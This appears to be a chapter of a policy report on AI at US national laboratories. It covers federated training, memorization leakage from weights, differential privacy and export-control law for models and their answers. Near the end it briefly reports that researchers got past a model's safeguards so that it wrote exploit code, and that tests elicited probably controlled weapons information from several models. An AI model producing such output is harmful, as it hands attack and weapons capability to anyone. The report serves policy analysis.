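### Federated training

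Federated training deals with the first of these failures. It trains one model on data at several sites without moving the data. A central server sends the same starting model to every site. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a while and sends back the new weights. The server averages them, giving sites with more data more influence:

new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from site k, nₖ is the number of records at that site, and n is the total number at all sites. Suppose three sites have 100, 300 and 600 records, and after training, one weight is 0.2 at the first site, 0.4 at the second and 0.5 at the third. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The server does this for every weight, sends the result back to the sites, and repeats the round until the model stops improving.

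In a September 2026 paper, Kotevska and colleagues describe two federations of national laboratories. In one, the three weapons laboratories continued training Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, on public scientific papers that appeared after the models' original training data ended. Livermore's El Capitan has AMD chips and the other two sites used Nvidia's, so the team needed software that ran on both. For the 8-billion-weight model, training speed grew almost in proportion to the number of computers, up to 32. The laboratories have since moved the system to classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on proprietary data held at all three sites.

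This project's published measurements cover speed on public papers, not how much the models learned. The team also divided the papers evenly, so each site had much the same kind of text, and averaging works best under those conditions. Real weapons data would differ more between sites, since Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons and the other two laboratories design the nuclear parts.

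The other federation came closer to that problem. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a public set of chemistry questions, using Aurora and Polaris at Argonne, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Perlmutter at Berkeley. Each machine trained on different kinds of question, such as chemical reactions on Aurora and the properties of molecules on Polaris. Over eight rounds of averaging, the model's test loss, a measure of its error, fell from 1.39 to 0.37. The federated model beat every model trained on one machine's data alone.

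This is good evidence that averaging can combine different specialties, but the comparison was fairly easy to win, because a model trained only on reactions will naturally do badly on a test that includes properties. A comparison with a model trained on all the questions in one place would have been more useful, and the team could have made it because the data were public. Without it, the results don't show how much accuracy is lost through federation.

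The engineering problems look solvable. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 gigabytes, which strained the shared computers that did the averaging until the laboratories and software developers found ways to compress it and send it in pieces. The chemistry team had reserved 64 nodes on each machine at the same time. In a smaller study, its jobs waited in each laboratory's normal queue instead, and the unpredictable waits could take up most of the total time. A newer method accounts for expected waits when combining the sites' work. In simulations with real queue delays, it reached its target accuracy 60% faster than existing methods.

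### Contracts and code reviews

The policy obstacles may last longer. Kotevska and colleagues argue that federations fail most often because institutions coordinate poorly, and that in regulated fields the agreements and approvals are frequently the slowest step. Every site has its own contracting office, lawyers, procurement rules and process for installing software. The scientists who want to share data also have different incentives from the staff responsible for protecting it. According to the paper, sharing in practice depends more on personal relationships than on policy.

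Each site must also decide whether to run somebody else's code on its most sensitive data. Having every site review the code duplicates work and produces inconsistent answers, while a single central office would become a bottleneck and its mistakes would affect every site. The paper favors a compromise in which reviewers sign the code they have checked and each site decides whose signatures to trust. The idea comes from a talk about a product made by Flower Labs, a federated-training software company that employs two of the paper's authors, but it is sensible. Laboratories already rely on one another's security clearances in much the same way.

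There is less evidence for these obstacles than for the engineering, and it comes largely from talks at a June 2026 conference. The problems were most pronounced in health projects, where privacy statutes apply. The paper doesn't give the time any laboratory waited for an approval. Still, the account fits Grisham's point that data-use agreements are missing between the department's own sites as well as with universities and companies.

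Federated training can also bypass a need-to-know rule unintentionally. Los Alamos may keep its files on site, but all three laboratories receive the averaged model, which was trained partly on those files. The laboratories should therefore agree at the start on who may use the finished model, because it is the main thing they are sharing and an agreement on the files alone would not cover it.

### What the weights give away

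The weights sent between sites can expose the training data. An attacker who sees a site's update may be able to reconstruct some of the site's records or test whether a particular record was in the training set. With only two sites, each can subtract its own share from the average and recover the other's weights exactly. Encryption can hide each site's contribution from the server, which then sees only the total, but each of the two sites can still use that total to recover the other's weights.

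The finished model is also a risk, because models can memorize their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) tested this by giving models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checking whether they continued it word for word. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorized more, and passages that appeared many times in the training data were more likely to be memorized. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, although most of the books tested were memorized much less.

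In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much data language models can store. They trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could do well only by memorizing it. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes.

A general language model's capacity to memorize is tiny compared with the text it learns from, so it can't store most of that text word for word. But a laboratory's restricted dataset may be small enough to fit. The table of 1,000 rubber seals from the earlier example would take up perhaps 30 kilobytes, and an 8-billion-weight model would have room for it 100,000 times over. This capacity is only an upper limit, and an already trained model has used much of it. Still, memorization is most likely when a model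 sees a small dataset many times during fine-tuning, which is also how a laboratory would normally adapt a public model to its own restricted data.

Sharing such a model can therefore amount to releasing the data. The federations in the September paper have not solved this problem. The weapons laboratories send only weights between sites and manage the remaining risk with other controls and release reviews, but Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated a way to measure leakage from shared weights at this scale. They also point to watermarks that could trace a leaked model to the site that leaked it, though only after the leak. The watermarking demonstration used ten participants and a standard set of small photographs.

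### Synthetic and surrogate data

A laboratory can also train on synthetic data instead of the restricted records. It fits a generative model to the real records and uses it to produce artificial ones. It then removes near-copies of the originals and checks that a model trained on the artificial set still works on real cases. If the checks were good, the resulting dataset resembles the original but contains none of its rows.

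Like any other model, the generator can memorize its training data, and it is most likely to reproduce unusual records nearly unchanged. Removing near-copies helps with this but doesn't protect a secret that is a pattern across many records. A good generator for the seal data would produce records for 1,000 fictional seals, including a batch that failed early in the same narrow temperature range as in the real data. A generator that missed this pattern would be safer to release but useless for predicting leaks.

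Surrogate data avoid this because they are not derived from the restricted records. A laboratory might simulate ordinary rubber from published equations, or use public data with a similar structure. The weapons laboratories, for example, tested their federation on public papers before moving it to classified machines. Surrogates are good for building and debugging software, and they let uncleared people help. But a model can't learn from surrogates what is only in the restricted data, so the last stage of training still has to happen inside the restricted environment.

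In a release request, data from a generator fitted to restricted records is easy to confuse with data from one that was not, since both are called "artificial data". A reviewer should ask which kind it is. If the generator was fitted to restricted records, the reviewer should examine the output for what it reveals, as they would examine a set of model weights.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of the four methods with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect what a training run produces. Training is differentially private if, for any two datasets that are identical except for one extra record in one of them, every possible outcome is at most e^ε times as likely with the record as without it, and vice versa. Epsilon (ε) measures the possible leak, and a smaller value is safer.

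To train this way, the laboratory first chooses ε. At each step, the software calculates how each record would change the weights and reduces any change above a fixed maximum to that maximum. It then adds up the changes, adds random noise, updates the model, and keeps a running total of the privacy loss. The output is an ordinary set of weights with a stated ε. Most practical versions also allow a very small probability, called δ (delta), that the limit does not hold.

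The guarantee limits how much an observer can learn about whether a record was in the training data. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it was, the odds are 1 to 1. With ε = 1, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.718, which raises the probability to at most 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. An observer who started at 1% could reach only about 2.7%. These limits hold whatever attack the observer uses and whatever else the observer knows, which testing could not establish.

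The protection weakens quickly when a secret is spread over several records. For k records together, the limit is k times ε:

| Records that share the secret | Limit on the odds (ε = 1) | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | × 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | × 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall well short of them, but with ten records the guarantee is too weak to rule out anything of interest.

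This is a serious limitation for a weapons laboratory. Hospitals adopted the idea to protect patients, and each patient is usually one record. A laboratory more often wants to protect a fact about a design, which may be visible in every record. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 seals come from the bad batch, all of them might leak early. If the laboratory then published the number of early leaks with the standard noise for ε = 1, the figure would typically be off by about one, and anyone could see that the batch was bad. To protect all 50 records together as well as it protected one, the laboratory would need ε = 0.02. The noise would then average 50 in magnitude, as large as the true count.

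Differential privacy is designed to hide individual records while preserving patterns that many records share, so it does not protect a secret that is itself a shared pattern. A better algorithm would not fix this, because the method is meant to preserve such patterns.

A federation can instead apply the guarantee to whole sites, so that the model would look much the same if one site had not taken part. This would protect a secret found at only one laboratory. The approach works well with thousands of participants, such as mobile phones, but with three laboratories the noise has to hide about a third of what the model learns.

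Even ordinary differential privacy reduces accuracy, sometimes a lot. Researchers are finding better ways to add the noise, but Kotevska and colleagues report that these have worked only in controlled experiments, not on the largest deployed systems. Differential privacy is a good choice for personnel files or medical records, where each person is a small part of the data. A low ε would not justify releasing a model of weapon parts.

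### How much data should be open?

All four methods are awkward substitutes for publication, so a laboratory should first ask whether it needs to restrict the data at all. Publishing lets other people reuse measurements that may have cost millions of dollars to make. For example, the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports fusion energy, wants the department to prioritize validating experimental fusion data and making them easy to find and reuse (*The Genesis Mission aims to accelerate fusion energy*, 2026). Magnetic fusion is already presumed unclassified under the nuclear regulation, so in much of this field the main obstacle to publication is cleaning and describing the data.

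Open data also let outsiders check results. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) writes from Los Alamos that weak records of where data came from can make even a correct result unusable, and that a reviewer should be able to trace a claim back to the measurement. Outside reviewers can't do that with a model whose training data are closed. The mission's first large funding call drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to the Department of Energy, far more than it could fund. Publishing a dataset would also let the unsuccessful teams work on the problem.

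The argument for withholding data is that releasing a dataset, like releasing weights, cannot be undone, and nobody can foresee every other dataset that someone will combine it with. Federal News Network's *Genesis Mission won't eliminate data boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns from anonymous health data and later gets access to infrastructure maps of the same regions. Each use may comply with policy, but together they may reveal where a population is most vulnerable, and a reviewer who approved the health data could not have known about the maps.

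Better AI strengthens both the case for publishing the weapons laboratories' data and the case for restricting it. DeBardeleben argues that as machine reasoning becomes abundant, good measurements become the scarce resource, and that the laboratories have records nobody can assemble elsewhere. If that is right, a published dataset will produce more science than it would have five years ago, because anyone with a capable model can work on it. A foreign weapons program with a capable model can also get more out of it.

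The balance therefore depends mostly on the subject. For fusion, astronomy or battery chemistry, a hostile reader gains little that the public doesn't, so the department should probably publish by default and have someone review large collections as a whole. Weapons records could do far more harm, and few outsiders have a legitimate use for them, so enclaves and federations among cleared sites are justified. Companies' proprietary data are simpler, because the owner can be paid or persuaded to share them.

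The hard cases are unclassified but sensitive, such as data on reactor materials or dangerous pathogens, and some simulation codes. An enclave is the best first step for these. A laboratory can give approved outsiders access for a year or two and record what they request and what reviewers refuse. This will provide some evidence of whether the data are dangerous, and the laboratory can still publish them afterwards.

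## Export control law in laboratory AI research

Reactor data and simulation codes are often unclassified, but export controls may still prevent a laboratory from sharing them with its whole staff. These controls apply inside the United States as well as at the border. Three federal departments have separate rules, and a laboratory's export control officer has to work out which rules apply before a foreign colleague sees the material.

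### Commerce, State and Energy

The broadest rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs. Under the bureau's *Part 734*, the EAR cover every item in the United States unless an exclusion applies, but not every covered item needs a license. The Commerce Control List gives a classification number to each type of item that the bureau specifically controls. All other items covered by the EAR fall into a catch-all category called EAR99.

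The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and related items on the U.S. Munitions List. The Energy Department has its own export rules, known as Part 810, for unclassified nuclear technology and assistance.

| Rules | Agency | What they cover | A laboratory example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | Commerce | Goods, software and technology, mostly civilian or with both civil and military uses | Source code for designing advanced chips |
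| ITAR | State | Arms and the technical data about them | A simulation of a missile guidance system |
| Part 810 | Energy, through NNSA | Technology and assistance for reactors, nuclear fuel and the production of nuclear material | Design data for a reactor core |

A fourth agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), controls exports of nuclear equipment and material. For example, the NRC regulates the sale of a reactor coolant pump abroad, while the Energy Department regulates the export of instructions for making the pump.

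Whether the EAR controls a dataset depends mainly on what the information is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information "necessary for" the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as repair. Images of distant galaxies aren't necessary for making or running any product, so they are outside the EAR even if unpublished. Measurements of how a jet engine blade cools may well be covered. Much of the laboratories' scientific data is probably more like the galaxy images, and an officer checking a list of controls can easily forget that.

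Part 810 has fairly precise boundaries for reactors. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, it covers components inside the reactor vessel or attached directly to it, the equipment that controls the power level, and the parts that contain or touch the primary coolant. It does not cover fusion reactors, or a power plant's diesel generators or switchyard. A model trained on data about a plant's reactor core could therefore fall under different rules from one trained on data about the same plant's generators.

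It is harder to determine which agency's rules apply to a model trained on mixed data. The EAR exclude anything that another agency controls exclusively, but a single weights file might reveal both missile data and reactor data. The State Department will formally rule on whether an item falls under its rules, and an officer with such a file should probably request a ruling, although it would be easier to train a separate model on each kind of data.

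### The order of questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* sets out the order in which an exporter should check the EAR. For an AI project inside the United States, it comes down to six questions:

1. Does another agency have exclusive control? If so, the officer follows that agency's rules and can stop here.
2. Is the information published, or does it result from fundamental research? If so, it is outside the EAR.
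3. Where is the item on the Commerce Control List? The entry gives its number and the reasons for controlling it, such as national security or missile technology.
4. Which country is it going to? The officer looks up the reason for control and the country in a chart, where an "X" means that the export needs a license. If the recipient is a foreign person in the United States, the officer uses that person's country.
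5. Who will receive it, and what will they do with it? The rules bar some recipients and some uses, such as work on missiles or chemical weapons, even for EAR99 items.
6. Does a license exception apply? If not, the laboratory has to apply for a license. Exceptions generally can't overcome the restrictions in question 5.

Exporters classify their own items and are responsible for any mistakes, although they have a right to ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a classification. Americans may not support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons projects, even with published information that anyone can download.

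Most open science leaves this process at the second question, so nobody has to look for the item on the list. This saves a lot of work, but projects can change. If a team decides in its third year to keep its model private, the officer has to classify three years of code and data that foreign colleagues have already seen.

Part 810 involves similar questions but has different approvals. A "general authorization" lets a laboratory share most reactor technology with listed countries and their citizens without asking first, though it must report what it shared. The Department of Energy added Thailand in June 2026, bringing the list to 51 destinations. Sharing with other countries requires a "specific authorization" from the Secretary of Energy, as does sharing enrichment or reprocessing technology with any country. A laboratory that is unsure can ask the department, which normally replies within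 30 days.

### Deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as releasing or otherwise transferring "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The transfer counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) a laboratory may be able to give a foreign scientist a working copy of a program without the license it would need to share the source code.

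A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. Permanent residents are treated like citizens whatever passport they hold, and Part 810 makes the same exception. A postdoctoral researcher who receives a green card can open files the next day that would have needed a license the day before. The rule is easy to apply, but it is a rough measure of risk because a green card doesn't change the researcher's loyalties or knowledge.

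The EAR and Part 810 treat people with several nationalities differently. Under the EAR, a person who was born Iranian and later became a French citizen counts as French. Under Part 810, the Energy Department considers both citizenships and tells employers to ask for advice. If the person has formally renounced the earlier citizenship, the department generally disregards it.

A "release" must reveal technology to a foreign person, which can happen through inspection of an item or through a conversation or written exchange. Walking past a machine or using it is not normally a release. The EAR's definition of "use" technology requires all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so operating instructions alone don't normally qualify. However, some entries on the control list name just one of the six, and information about that one is then enough. SLAC's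 *Deemed Export* warns staff at the California national laboratory that hands-on training can be a release if it conveys "use" technology for controlled equipment.

The same distinction applies to computers. A foreign scientist who runs a job on a supercomputer learns the result, but not how to make the computer's chips. An engineer who explains the chips' unpublished design to that scientist may be making a deemed export.

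According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a file, such as permission to open it, is not a release because it reveals nothing. A laboratory would be unwise to rely on this if its AI assistant searches shared folders. The assistant could find a controlled report that a foreign scientist has never opened and quote from it in answer to the scientist's innocent question. The assistant should therefore search only the files that the laboratory has approved for that user.

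Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it is encrypted from end to end, nobody else has the key, and the owner doesn't deliberately store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. This exception doesn't cover an ordinary training run on a foreign cloud, because training needs the data in readable form. Since the exception is part of the EAR, a laboratory can't assume that it also applies to reactor technology under Part 810.

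### Published information

Two exclusions keep most academic science outside the EAR, and the simpler one covers published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A team can also send a dataset to a journal's foreign reviewers before publication, provided it intends to make the data public if the journal accepts them.

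Under the condition on further dissemination, a dataset may not count as published if the laboratory puts it online but approves each user or forbids users to pass it on. The same applies to an "open-weight" model whose license prohibits redistribution. Officers should therefore read the license before treating an "open" model as published.

The exclusion also covers only what was published. If a team fine-tunes a public model on private data, the new weights don't become public just because the original weights were. A few things stay controlled even after publication, including some encryption software and computer files that are ready to use on a machine tool to make a gun.

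Publishing research can break other rules even when the EAR doesn't apply. An older question-and-answer supplement to the EAR (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) describes a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The paper would be outside the EAR, but publishing it without clearance could still bring penalties under other laws.

### Fundamental research

The fundamental research exclusion applies to work before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. It covers technology and software that arise during the research as well as the final results, so a foreign team member can see work in progress without a license.

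Research commonly loses this protection when a sponsor can veto publication. A company that pays for research may check a paper for patentable ideas or its own private data, as long as a patent check delays publication only temporarily. But if the sponsor can use the review to decide whether to withhold the results, the work no longer counts as fundamental research, according to the University of California. Limits on which nationalities may take part can have the same effect, so Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* asks staff to send contracts with such terms to the university's research security office.

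National laboratories get special treatment because they review almost everything before release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centers can still count as intending to publish when the review is part of their institution's own system for controlling releases. Without this rule, routine release review might end the fundamental research exclusion for all of a laboratory's research. A general reminder in a contract that export laws apply doesn't end the exclusion either. If a publication restriction does end it, the results can qualify again once the restriction expires.

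The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled material that goes into it. If a company lends a team its private turbine design, the team still needs to check whether foreign members may see it, even if the team plans to publish its findings. If a user can extract the design from a model trained on it, the weights are both a research result and a copy of a controlled input, and the rule doesn't specify how to treat them. On a cautious reading, the design remains controlled even if the weights count as a result.

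Technology or software from a laboratory's research becomes subject to the EAR once the laboratory decides to restrict it. If the laboratory publishes a method and code but withholds the weights, the export control officer then has to classify the weights, and foreign team members who helped train the model may need a license to keep using them, so laboratories have a reason to decide early what they will publish. A company that waits to see how good a model is before deciding whether to sell it can't easily claim that it always intended to publish the weights.

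Part 810 and ITAR have similar exclusions, but with different limits. Part 810 excludes publicly available technology and the results of fundamental research. ITAR limits its fundamental research exclusion to work in the United States, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes it as covering research at universities. A national laboratory shouldn't assume that it qualifies just because a university does. ITAR also recognizes only particular ways of making information public, so material on an open website may be uncontrolled under the EAR but still controlled under ITAR.

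### Three colleagues, two models and a cluster

Suppose a US citizen, a permanent resident and a visa holder from India work together at an open laboratory. They use a published open-weight model whose license lets anyone copy it, and an unpublished version they fine-tuned on simulations of a new reactor core. A reactor company supplied the design under a confidentiality agreement and doesn't want the fine-tuned model released. The team runs both models on a cluster of chips that can't be exported to some countries without a license.

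| | US citizen | Permanent resident | Visa holder from India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | Free | Free | Free |
| Unpublished reactor model | Free in the United States, within the company's terms | Free in the United States, within the company's terms | Needs review, and probably authorization from the Secretary of Energy |
| Cluster | Free to use | Free to use | Free to use for uncontrolled work; unpublished technical details of the chips need review |

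The published model itself is not restricted for any of the three, because anyone can download it and pass it on. The law does restrict their conduct, and none of them may use the model to help a foreign weapons program.

Part 810, rather than the EAR, applies to the reactor model because the simulations concern a reactor core. The fundamental research exclusion doesn't apply because the design is private and the company won't allow publication. The Energy Department's guidance treats India as not on its general list, so the Indian visa holder would probably need a specific authorization. A general authorization covers some foreign employees at plants with an NRC license, but national laboratories generally operate under the Energy Department's own authority and can't use it. A French visa holder could probably work on the model under the separate general authorization for listed countries,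 and the laboratory would report the work afterwards.

The officer also has to decide which kinds of access the review covers. Giving the visa holder a copy of the weights is the clearest transfer, since he or she could then query the model without limit. A few good questions through a chat window might also produce the core's dimensions, though this kind of access seems safer. If the laboratory wants to avoid applying for authorization, it should instead give the visa holder access only to a different model, trained on a published reactor design.

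Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens inside the country, so a citizen and a permanent resident are free to share a reactor model with each other. The rules restrict both at the border, and neither can take the model on a laptop to a conference abroad and show it to colleagues there without checking Part 810.

All three may run jobs on the cluster. The chips are goods, and the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code, so using the chips in the United States is not an export. The visa holder still can't use the cluster to open the reactor model, because permission to use a machine doesn't extend to everything stored on it. The visa holder also needs the department's approval to work at the site. Shipping a chip abroad would be an ordinary export, while logging in from another country raises a separate, disputed question about remote access.

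Small changes to the facts would change these answers. If the team had used a published reactor design and planned to publish the weights, the visa holder could probably work on the model freely as fundamental research. If the simulations were of a fusion reactor, Part 810 would not apply and the officer would redo the analysis under the EAR.

### Can a model's answer be an export?

Access through a chat window poses a problem for export controls because the visa holder would receive only the model's answers, not the model. Just Security's article argues that an answer can be controlled technology. The rules define technical data and technology by what the information is useful for, and make no exception for machine-generated information. A working missile guidance design is equally dangerous whether it comes from a stolen document or a chatbot.

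The article supports this with tests by the Law Reform Institute. A specialist who used to help the State Department decide what ITAR covers judged answers from the models of four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

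This is reasonable evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and the institute has kept the categories secret to avoid helping people misuse them. The article also doesn't explain how the specialist ruled out information that was already public, which is the hardest part of the judgment.

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. A foreign user who queries an AI model is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is probably the company that built and runs the model and gives the user access. Its analysis does not cover open-weight models, which the company cannot control after release.

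The company may be liable even if it doesn't know that an answer is controlled. Civil penalties for export violations follow strict liability, so the government doesn't have to prove knowledge or intent. According to the article, a company would not automatically escape liability even if a user had tricked its model. Knowledge does matter for some other violations, such as proceeding with a transaction that the company knows will break the rules. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability", which officials can infer from willful avoidance of the facts. A company that stopped testing its models to avoid discovering controlled answers would therefore be taking a risk. As with the Atomic Energy Act, though, knowing of a general risk seems different from knowing about a particular answer.

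Most models are trained largely on public text, but Just Security gives three reasons why the defense that their answers are already published may fail. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contains. Some of its sources may not meet the legal definition of published, especially under ITAR. And giving an answer to one user doesn't publish it.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published information, whatever document it appears in. An engineer who emails a foreign colleague a summary of three public papers isn't publishing anything, but the facts in the email are still public and still outside the EAR. The same should be true of a chatbot's summary. Under classification rules, a compilation of unclassified facts can be classified, but the EAR's exclusion for published information has no equivalent rule. On this view, an answer assembled from public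 sources is controlled only if the model adds nonpublic information that someone needs to make or use a controlled item.

The EAR's exclusion for published information is the best reply to the Just Security article, and it covers a large share of the model answers that the article raises as a concern. It does not cover all of them, because a model might calculate a missing dimension or improve a published design. Under the EAR's definition of technology, modifying a design creates a new item, and the information about that item is new technology. If the modified design is for something on the control list, publication of the original does not exempt the new information.

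The Harvard Law Review essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that each answer might be an instance of technology. It accepts that an answer is plainly released to the user. But a user has at most potential access to an answer that doesn't exist yet, and the bureau has said that potential access is not a release. If this reasoning is right, the theory supports penalties for particular answers better than it supports an advance ban on using the model. Commerce's earlier opinions on cloud software also support this view. According to Mayer Brown (2026), they treat remote access as outside export controls when no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions don't settle the status of answers, though, because whether an answer transfers technology is still in dispute.

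There is also a practical objection, which the Just Security article largely accepts. Deciding whether one piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location. A public chatbot answers in seconds, and its users can lie about both. Blocking every subject on the control lists would make it useless for much of engineering, while foreign models would still answer the same questions. The article recommends that officials concentrate on the most dangerous technologies and not demand perfect compliance. This is sensible policy, but until the agencies adopt it, companies have to rely on officials' restraint in enforcing the rules.

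These objections are a stronger defense for a public chatbot than for a laboratory. A laboratory knows its users' nationalities, usually knows what it trained the model on, and can keep a record of every answer. Its nuclear work also falls under a stricter rule. Under the Energy Department's guidance on Part 810, an analysis of public information may be controlled if the analysis itself is not public. A model trained entirely on published reactor documents could therefore give a visa holder a controlled answer, while an equivalent answer about a product covered by the EAR might not be controlled.

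The treatment of fundamental research gives laboratories some protection from export controls. If a scientist uses a model in an open project and intends to publish the results, the model's answers seem to arise during fundamental research, so a foreign colleague can read them. This protection applies to a model that predicts the properties of battery materials, but not to one trained on a company's private reactor design.

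For models of the second kind, Just Security recommends a technology control plan, which laboratories and universities already use for sensitive equipment. Under such a plan, the laboratory screens the users, trains them in export rules, restricts physical and digital access, logs what they ask and audits the results. This is practical for a reactor model with a dozen users. It would be very expensive for a chatbot that serves a whole laboratory. In that case, it makes more sense to keep controlled data out of the model and the files it can search.

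## Export controls placed on AI models themselves

The export rules for data and software depend on what information a file contains or reveals. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has also twice placed controls on AI models themselves, whatever their training data. It never enforced the first, a rule for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. In June 2026 it required licenses for two named Anthropic models, then withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

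### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Sending such weights to any country required a license. BIS used the amount of computing as a rough measure of ability, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The limit was about double the amount used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry initially covered no existing models.

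The control was also unlikely to cover any model that a national laboratory trained. A supercomputer sustaining 10^19 operations per second would take nearly four months to reach the computing limit, and few laboratories could give one model their largest machine for that long.

BIS exempted all open-weight models. A closed model built from an open one was covered only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. The same supercomputer would need at least 29 days to do that much training. A laboratory that fine-tuned a public model on its own data would normally use far less, so it could have kept the result private without needing a license under this entry.

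The entry also did not cover any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This was sensible, because there is little point in restricting an ability that anyone can get by downloading an open-weight model.

For these weights, the deemed export rule did not apply to foreign staff who were "permanent regular employees" of organizations headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners. A laboratory's permanent foreign staff would have qualified for this exemption, but a visiting student or a researcher on a short contract might not have.

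In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS restricted weights more tightly when they left the country. Organizations from listed partner countries could receive them without a license if they met security standards, but BIS would presumptively deny licenses to everyone else. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled American chips.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". An announcement cannot repeal a regulation, though some later accounts, including Harvard Law Review's essay on the June order, treat this as the date of repeal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*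 (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that companies that had ignored the rule still faced some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring an export case.

The actual repeal took effect on November 19, 2026. A new rule on chips removed entry 4E091, along with the provision on weights trained abroad and the license exception for listed partners, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). As of early December 2026, model weights have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List. A file of weights can still need a license because of the technology it reveals, such as an unpublished jet engine design, and BIS can require a license for a specific model by letter. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

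### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Accounts conflict on what the government wanted beforehand. A person close to Anthropic said officials had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Both accounts could be true if they describe different officials.

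Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an "individually-validated license" to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

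The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover.

On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards, probably because officials could vet a short list of Mythos users but not the general public.

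Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report any malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for future releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions in July and that the government never published any of this in the Federal Register.

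In the same month, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without an export order. The review of new models that President Trump set up on June 2 was officially voluntary, but after June 12 a company that refused such a request had good reason to expect an export-control letter too.

### The security case

The government had a serious reason to worry about these models. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so bypassing them completely would give those skills to anyone with an account. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems. Lutnick's letter cited laws covering civilian technology that an adversary's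 military intelligence services could use.

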